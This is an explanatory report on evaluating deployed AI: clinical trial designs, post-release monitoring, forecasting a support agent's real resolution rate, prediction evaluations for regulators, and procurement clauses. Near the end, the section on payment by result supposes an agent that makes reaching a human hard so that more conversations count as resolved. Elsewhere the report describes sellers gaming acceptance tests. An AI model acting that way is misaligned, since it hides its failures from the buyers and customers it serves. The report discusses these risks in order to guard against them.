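Suppose a warning system reduces deaths from 4% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial that assigns individual patients needs about 5,300 in each group, or 10,600 in total. If it assigns wards instead, the total has to be larger by a factor called the design effect:

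design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of patients per ward, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among patients on the same ward. With 500 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 5.99, so the trial needs about 63,000 patients, compared with 2,500 for the local test of accuracy.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system, and sites switch to it in a random order until all of them have it.

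| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With |

*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a trial across Brazilian cities, gives several reasons for this design: sites accept it more readily because they all eventually get the system, it suits organisations that can't train everyone at once, and researchers can compare each site with itself as well as with others.

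The analysis has to adjust for the date, because most use of the system comes late in the trial. Suppose the system has no effect but the death rate falls anyway, from 5% in the first two-month period to 4.5%, 4% and 3.5% in the later ones. The average death rate in the table is then 4.67% in the cells without the system and 3.83% in those with it, so simply comparing the two averages would make it look as if the system prevented about one death in six. Comparing groups only within the same two-month period removes this error.

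The University of Wisconsin tested an AI scribe in a stepped-wedge trial with three waves. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving everyone the scribe at once would have been impractical. Entry requirements included an Apple device, at least 20 patient visits a week and a willingness to use the technology (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Randomising the start date made the comparison fair, but the trial estimates the scribe's effect for people willing to use it, who are not necessarily typical.

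In this case, the enthusiasm seems to have lasted as more practitioners got the scribe. The typical participant used it for 71% of notes. By January 2026 the hospital system had extended it to 556 practitioners, who used it for 64% of the notes where they could use it. The two percentages are measured slightly differently, and heavy use does not show that later users felt the same relief from exhaustion.

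Even a randomised trial's results can depend on how the data are analysed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* gives the time saved on documentation as 30 minutes a day. Afshar and Baumann found that converting the records to an eight-hour day had created some false extreme values. When they excluded the top 0.5% of observations, the time saved on notes was 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes. A hospital budgeting for the AI notetaker would do better to use the lower figure.

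### Should trials come before release?

*Position* (Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that developers of clinical AI should use benchmarks only to find promising models. They should justify deployment with evidence from prospective studies, which collect new data after the study begins. The paper notes that some models with excellent benchmark scores have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients.

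In one version of its abstract, *Position* claims that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness", but in the version on the conference's page it makes the milder claim that they "often tell us very little" about it. Under either claim, a very bad score, such as Devin's, can still be a reason to reject a system. The proposal is also less demanding than it may seem, because a silent trial counts as a prospective study.

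The main objection is that trials can take longer than the useful life of the model.

| Study | Design | Data collection | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health's AI scribes | Randomised by doctor | November 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 |
| Warning system for cardiac arrest, four South Korean hospitals | Stepped-wedge | April 2025 to March 2026 | Expected in 2027 |
| MASAI, breast cancer screening | Randomised by patient | April 2021 to December 2025 | 2026 |

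*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* gives the dates of the South Korean trial. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening to count the cancers it had missed, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Agents have improved so quickly on the Remote Labor Index that if testing one took as long as any of these trials, buyers would probably no longer want that product by the end.

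People who find this objection convincing tend to prefer an early, limited release with close monitoring. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, do not argue against trials, but they give a reason to keep measuring after release: testing beforehand cannot fully anticipate changes in users' behaviour, shifts in the mix of cases or new uses for a system. They propose treating monitoring as a statistical problem, in which an organisation sets a limit in advance and continuously estimates the risk that the system is breaking it.

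Setting the limit can be the hardest part. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. ProPublica and the developer were using different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the argument.

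Monitoring can also raise false alarms. The Wisconsin team checked its scribe for sudden changes over rolling two-week periods, because the vendor could alter the product without notice. If a team makes 26 separate checks a year and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 74% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^26). It was therefore sensible for the Wisconsin team to treat a warning as a reason to investigate.

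A more serious problem is that a warning system can look less accurate when staff act on its alarms and prevent the events it predicted. In the invented hospital with 135 alarms, 40 of the flagged patients deteriorated. If nurses respond to the alarms and prevent half of those cases, only 20 will deteriorate, and the measured PPV will fall from 30% to 15%. A hospital that monitored only this figure might switch off a system that was saving lives. It would need a comparison group to tell whether the system was helping, so monitoring can't fully replace a trial.

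Testing the whole service instead of a single model is one way to get evidence that stays useful when the model changes. MASAI tested a reading procedure as well as software, and Kaiser's programme depended on its nurses. If such a service works with one model, it may well work with a better one, although someone still has to check that the new model is better on the hospital's own patients.

Regulators can also approve updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the maker of a medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application. This works well for a developer who retrains a model on more scans, but less well for one who replaces the language model inside an assistant with a new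 one that behaves differently in ways the plan doesn't cover.

Buyers can repeat the cheap tests after every update, because comparing two versions on the same cases takes fewer cases than measuring either one precisely. Suppose both versions run on the 2,500 cases and give the same answer for 88 of the 100 positive ones. Of the other 12, the new version catches ten and the old version catches two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The test can therefore detect an improvement of eight percentage points in sensitivity, even though each version's own sensitivity is uncertain by about eight points either way.

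Early release is easiest to justify when people can easily notice and correct mistakes, as with a draft note that the doctor reads before signing. It is much harder to justify for a system that decides whose mammogram gets a second look, because a missed cancer may not be found for two years. If an organisation has to release a system in stages anyway, drawing lots for the order takes little extra effort and turns the release into a trial.

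### FRAME and CIRCLE

FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, aims to run large user tests that many organisations can share, so that the results are easier to compare than those of separate pilots. Schwartz and Waters describe two main parts. In the "testing sandbox", thousands of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report where they got confused, corrected the output or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, and comparing the two would show the effect of involving real people. The "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how often people have to redo work or how success varies between languages.

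A transport company, for instance, could learn which steps in planning routes and notifying customers the AI can handle alone and which still need a dispatcher. Companies would not have to reveal their own data, and the figures would not come from the vendor.

CIRCLE is a procedure for planning this kind of evaluation. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, divide it into six stages, whose initials give the name:

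1. Contextualize: ask the people affected what they hope for and fear.
2. Identify: turn those concerns into things an evaluator can observe, and choose the methods.
3. Represent: run the tests with suitable people and tasks.
4. Compare: analyse the results against the original concerns.
5. Learn: explain the findings to the people who have to decide.
6. Extend: keep monitoring after the decision.

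Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a school considering a chatbot. Teachers worry that they and their students will rely on it too much. The evaluators turn this worry into observable signs, such as whether teachers review the chatbot's material less carefully and leave more decisions to it. A standard benchmark of the chatbot's knowledge would not measure either.

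Both are still mainly proposals. Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's infrastructure as under development, and the school is an illustration, not a trial. There is good evidence for the problem they want to solve, including the poor results of the simulated patients that Bean and colleagues tried in place of real people, but it doesn't show that FRAME's indicators will predict what happens in a particular company. Its participants would also do set tasks for a study instead of their own jobs, so they might be more patient with the software, or less careful, than employees.

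In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a related framework that gives outside assessors interview questions and a scoring guide for both the system and the way an organisation built it. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found specific problems in both. They also interviewed six experts. But they say it would take long studies across many fields to show whether better processes cause better results.

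### Do the costlier designs really predict better?

Very little direct evidence shows which evaluation designs predict deployment better. Researchers would need to evaluate the same group of systems with several designs, deploy them all, and see which design's results came closest to the systems' performance in real use. Nobody appears to have done this for the designs described here. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that even direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use is limited.

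The belief that a silent trial predicts better than a test on old records therefore rests mostly on reasoning about which errors each design removes, and on single cases like the kidney model. That reasoning is fairly strong for accuracy, because a silent trial uses the live data the system will receive. It is weaker for using a randomised trial to predict results elsewhere. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that most took place at a single centre. For a very different hospital, a simple test on its own records can be a better guide than a randomised trial done elsewhere.

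OpenAI's study of simulated deployment comes closest to a proper comparison. It scored two kinds of test and a forecast of no change against the same real results, but it covered only a few models from one company. Comparing the clinical designs would require many more systems than anyone has followed so far. If a design's results had a correlation of 0.7 with later results across 20 systems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show that it was better than a design with a correlation of 0.5. Hospitals could increase the number of systems available for comparison by publishing their results from each stage of testing alongside the results a year after release, including for systems they decided to drop.

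## How can a buyer turn a claim into a forecast?

A hypothetical furniture retailer gets 10,000 support requests a month. A seller tells the retailer's managers that an AI agent "resolves 80% of support requests". The managers can't plan staffing or judge the price from that claim alone, but they can turn it into a forecast with some inexpensive tests and a little arithmetic.

### Making the claim checkable

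Companies that sell customer service agents do not agree on what "resolved" means. Intercom, whose agent is called Fin, charges $0.99 for each resolution by chat or email. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which includes staying silent for 24 hours after the last answer. If a frustrated customer gives up, the conversation therefore counts as resolved unless the software detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. A phone call that drops for any reason after at least one answer also counts. Yet Intercom tells buyers on Fin's marketing page, *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, that it counts only cases where the issue was "confirmed solved".

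Zendesk, a rival of Intercom, generally waits 72 hours and has an AI check that the bot's response was relevant before counting a conversation as resolved. For some automatic replies, it only requires that nobody writes back. An 80% resolution rate from Zendesk would therefore not mean the same as 80% from Intercom.

The retailer could restate the claim as a forecast that the agent will close at least 80% of all the requests customers send in a month without help from staff, and that those customers will not contact the retailer about the same problem again, through any channel, within seven days.

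The words "all the requests" matter as much as the seven days. The seller might exclude 275 of every 1,000 requests as beyond the agent's scope. If the agent resolves 580 of the other 725, the seller can truthfully report a resolution rate of 80%, but the retailer's staff still have to handle 42% of all the requests.

The new wording still misses customers who believe a wrong answer, such as someone told that a broken chair is out of warranty when it isn't. So staff also need to check a random sample of closed requests and count the mistakes separately.

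### How much a demonstration should change the buyer's mind

Before seeing the product, the managers think there is a 30% chance that it is good enough to buy. They base this on how similar tools have worked out for other companies, a simple form of reference-class forecasting. The seller then shows the agent handling several requests perfectly. The managers estimate that 95% of good systems would pass a prepared showing like this, but so would 80% of poor ones, because the seller chose the requests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is good is now:

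(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 34%

The demonstration has raised the chance by only four percentage points. A failure would have been much more informative, because it would have lowered the chance to about 10%.

In a blind test, the retailer chooses requests that the seller has not seen. If 80% of good systems and 20% of poor ones would pass, a pass raises the chance that the system is good from 30% to 63%. About eight independent prepared demonstrations would have the same effect, but repeats of the same script are not independent. A buyer can turn part of a sales meeting into a blind test by bringing a few real requests, with customers' names removed, and asking the presenter to run them.

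The 95% and 80% are guesses, so other values are worth trying. If only 40% of poor systems could pass the prepared demonstration, a pass would raise the chance to 50%.

### Testing past requests

A 63% chance justifies a larger test but probably not a purchase. The retailer draws 200 past requests at random and has the agent answer them without seeing what staff wrote. Experienced employees grade the answers, which are mixed with colleagues' old replies so that the graders can't tell which are the agent's. They judge that the agent resolved 116 of the requests, or 58%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 65%, well below the claimed 80%.

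Customers can't reopen last year's requests, so the retailer has to use the grades in place of the seven-day rule. It can use the old staff replies to help check the grades, because it knows which of those customers came back. If 10% of the customers whose replies were graded as resolving the problem came back, the retailer should lower the 58% to about 52%. In this example, the grades prove reliable. A silent trial could then show whether the agent also works with live data.

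The average also depends on how many requests are hard. In the sample, 18 of the 200 requests were hard (9%). The agent resolved 4 of those (22%) and 112 of the 182 easy ones (62%). The retailer is about to launch a web page where customers can track deliveries and book returns themselves. That will remove many easy requests, and the managers expect 30% of the remaining requests to be hard.

- One-tenth hard: 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 22% = 58%
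- Three-tenths hard: 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 22% = 50%

The 50% is less certain than the 58% because it gives more weight to the result for hard requests, of which only 18 were tested. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 9% to 45%. Testing another 50 hard requests would improve the forecast more than testing another 50 easy ones.

### What the agent is worth

Each request the agent resolves saves the retailer $5 in staff time. The graders also found that the agent handled 24 of the 200 requests (12%) wrongly, for example by refunding the wrong order. The managers estimate that such a mistake costs $12 on average. The seller charges $1 for every request, resolved or not.

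| Per request | Seller's figures, no errors | Retailer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 80% × $5 = $4.00 | 50% × $5 = $2.50 |
| Cost of mistakes | $0.00 | 12% × $12 = $1.44 |
| Fee | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Net value | $3.00 | $0.06 |

For 10,000 requests a month, the net value is $600, not the $30,000 implied by the seller's figures. The net value fell by 98% even though the resolution rate fell by less than half, because the fee stayed the same and the seller's figures had left out mistakes. If the agent mishandled 13% of requests instead of 12%, the retailer would lose money. The $600 also has to cover the cost of connecting the agent to the retailer's order system.

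If mistakes are equally common among easy and hard requests, the retailer gains $0.66 on each easy request the agent handles and loses $1.34 on each hard one. If the retailer could recognise hard requests in advance and send them straight to staff, the net value would rise from $0.06 to $0.46 per request received.

A sample of 200 will probably miss very rare, expensive mistakes, so the $12 average could be too low. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Behaviors* estimates such risks for language models, using the finding that the risk of the worst queries in a set follows a power law as the number of queries grows. It uses this pattern to forecast the risk for much larger sets, then compares the forecasts with measurements. A seller with many customers is better placed to do this than one retailer.

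### Writing down the forecast and a stopping rule

"About 50%" is too vague to check. Chance in the test sample gives the estimate a standard error of about four percentage points. The managers widen this to six because they may be wrong about the share of hard requests, and because customers may behave differently when they know they are writing to an AI. They then write down that the agent will resolve 50% of its first 10,000 live requests, with an 80% chance of a result between 42% and 58%. They also give probabilities for three statements:

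- It will resolve at least 45% of the requests (80%).
- It will resolve at least 49%, roughly the break-even point if mistakes stay at 12% (57%).
- It will handle no more than 15% wrongly (80%).

They also decide before the launch when they would stop. They will switch the agent off if it has lost more than $0.33 per request on average after 1,000 requests, or if it has lost any money overall after 10,000. The early limit is looser because the average over 1,000 requests has a standard error of about $0.17. An agent whose true average value is $0.06 per request has about a 1% chance of failing the first check. An agent that resolves 40% of requests and mishandles 14%, losing $0.68 per request on average, has about a 98% chance of failing it.

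A manager who checked the figures daily and stopped after the first bad one would reject many good systems. But the people who chose the agent may find reasons to continue, for instance by reclassifying mistakes as requests that staff would also have got wrong. Someone outside the project should therefore count the mistakes.

### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the agent resolves 47% of the first 10,000 requests and handles 13% wrongly. The managers can score their probabilities with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each statement, they take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false) and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and a perfect score is 0.

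| Statement | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 45% resolved | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least 49% resolved | 0.57 | 0 | 0.32 |
| At most 15% handled wrongly | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.13 |

Giving every statement a probability of 50% would score 0.25, and fully believing the seller, with 100% for each statement, would score 0.33. The retailer's forecast scored better than either, even though the agent loses $0.21 per request and the managers must switch it off under the stopping rule.

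Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by exaggerating. A manager who believes a statement has a 57% chance of being true can expect a score of about 0.25 by reporting 57%, and 0.43 by reporting 100%. But a manager who picks the statements can improve the score by adding some that are almost certain, such as "it will resolve at least 5%". The company can prevent this by settling the statements in advance and comparing the score with that of a simple forecast. Three statements about one product are also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the scores become more useful over many purchases.

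### GovAI's proposal to grade predictions

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes a way to test how well developers understand their own models. Chan calls the method a "prediction evaluation" and gives the example of a regulator that has to approve risky models before release.

1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
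2. The regulator builds a new set of tests of the same general kind, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. It describes the new tests to the developer in detail but prevents the developer from running them.
4. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't know how far its original results apply to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

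Chan says that guessing yes or no should give 50% accuracy. That baseline is too low if the model succeeds at most of the tasks, because a developer could beat it by always answering "yes". Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, which would largely solve this problem. Asking for probabilities would help too. Two developers might both be right about eight tasks out of ten, but one who claimed to be certain each time would have a Brier score of 0.20, while one who always said 80% would have a score of 0.16 (lower is better).

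The conditions are controlled because a developer could game the process by secretly running the tests. A regulator may want to punish developers more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, but that would give developers a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests also grading developers' reasoning, or penalising those who consistently overestimate.

Chan mainly questions whether the predictions are worth the effort, since a regulator could just run a wider range of tests. That is a strong objection when tests are easy to run. Predictions are more useful when nobody can test every situation the model will meet, but they only cover results on a second set of tests, so a developer could predict those well and still be wrong about real use. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* describes a related but more demanding idea, in which developers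 would have to predict a model's outputs on new prompts, possibly at regular points during training.

The retailer could use the method by describing 50 unseen requests to the seller and asking which ones the agent will resolve. If the seller can predict the failures, the retailer can send those requests to staff, which in this example is worth up to $0.40 per request.

### Acceptance tests and payment by result

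Unless the contract says otherwise, the seller loses little if the agent resolves 50% of requests instead of 80%. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that tests bring their full benefit only when combined with other tools, such as commitments, reputation and penalties. Buyers often have to add such terms themselves. For example, the European Union's model clauses for public buyers contain no conditions on acceptance, payment or liability, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can make negotiations drag on or fail, and that even a strict contract will not remove all the risk.

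An acceptance test lets the retailer withhold payment until the agent reaches an agreed result on the retailer's own requests. SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2024), a set of sample contract terms, includes a heading for acceptance testing, but the version that favours suppliers marks the heading "n/a" because the terms are for a model that is assumed to be ready to use. AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, guidance for Australian government buyers, recommends specifying the test method, test duration and approval process in advance.

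Sellers can game an acceptance test by tuning the agent to requests they have already seen, or by retaking the test until they pass by luck. If the pass mark is 50% of 200 requests, an agent that resolves 44% of requests on average has about a 5% chance of passing. With five attempts on different samples, its chance of passing at least once is about 23%. The contract should limit the number of attempts and require new requests each time. A buyer who regrets the purchase can also cheat by grading harshly, so both sides need a neutral person to settle disputes.

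If the retailer pays by result, the seller earns less when the agent resolves fewer requests. A seller who expects to resolve 80% of requests should be willing to replace the $1 fee per request with $1.25 per resolution, since 80% of $1.25 is $1. If the agent resolved only 50%, the retailer would then pay $0.625 per request instead of $1, raising the agent's net value from $0.06 to about $0.44 per request. A seller's refusal is some evidence that it doesn't believe its own figure, though it may just want a predictable income.

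This kind of payment rewards the seller for anything that counts as a resolution. The seller can earn more from an agent that makes it hard to reach a person than from one that tells customers it cannot help. Under Intercom's rules, if a customer asks for a person but doesn't supply the details the software requests, the company using Fin still pays for a resolution. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation, but the rules list no refund if the customer phones instead. The retailer could ask for a refund whenever a customer returns through any channel within seven days, and a deduction for each mistake that staff find in a random sample.

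Buyers can exploit the charging rules as well. Intercom charges when Fin transfers a customer to staff as part of a procedure the buyer has set up, but not when it does so under the buyer's general rules, so a buyer might avoid some charges by moving the transfer instruction from the procedure to the general rules. The charging rules are complicated enough that Intercom once explained them wrongly. It told buyers at an event that they would not pay if a member of staff replied after Fin, and admitted the mistake after bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its customer forum. Buyers would have to pay in that case unless the customer had asked for more help.

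### The right to publish tests

Some standard contracts restrict testing or make it risky to publish the results. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) bars customers from accessing its services to monitor performance or for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes an NVIDIA contract that forbids customers to disclose benchmark results without written permission, with some exceptions. It also describes a term for Amazon's AI service Bedrock that lets Amazon test a customer's products and publish the results if the customer publishes a benchmark of Bedrock.

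Sellers reasonably worry that a rival could choose bad settings and publish a misleading result. But if only flattering results are published, the next buyer will start by overestimating the product's quality. The retailer could ask for the right to publish its results, settings and method after giving the seller two weeks to point out errors. The seller could try to delay publication by demanding endless corrections, so the contract should make the two-week limit final. The retailer could also use the threat of a bad report to get a discount and then publish nothing. To prevent that, it could commit before the test to publishing the results, whatever they are.

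### Notice of model changes

A test result may no longer apply once the seller replaces the underlying model. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, addressed this in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar systems that process government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the outputs less truthful or weakens safeguards. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a seller's general ban on benchmarking should not stop an agency from running those tests.

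The clause also gives agencies time to try a new model before the old one disappears, at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this structure but points out several weaknesses. The contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide the access. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the harmful change, so a contractor that doesn't look for problems may never have to report one. A seller could also halve the testing time by calling a major change minor.

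Fifteen days would be tight for the furniture retailer. It has to wait seven days to see whether a customer comes back, so it could use only requests from the first eight days. It could rerun its 200 past requests sooner if it had kept them and the grading instructions. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an earlier draft of the clause, treated the government's test questions as government data, which the government had no duty to show the contractor. The retailer could ask for a similar rule, because a seller who knew the 200 requests could tune the new model to them.

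A seller that builds its agent on another company's model may not control when that model changes. In that case, the GSA clause requires the contractor to pass on the other company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A seller that waited six weeks to pass on that 61-day notice would have left its customers less than three weeks to test the replacement.
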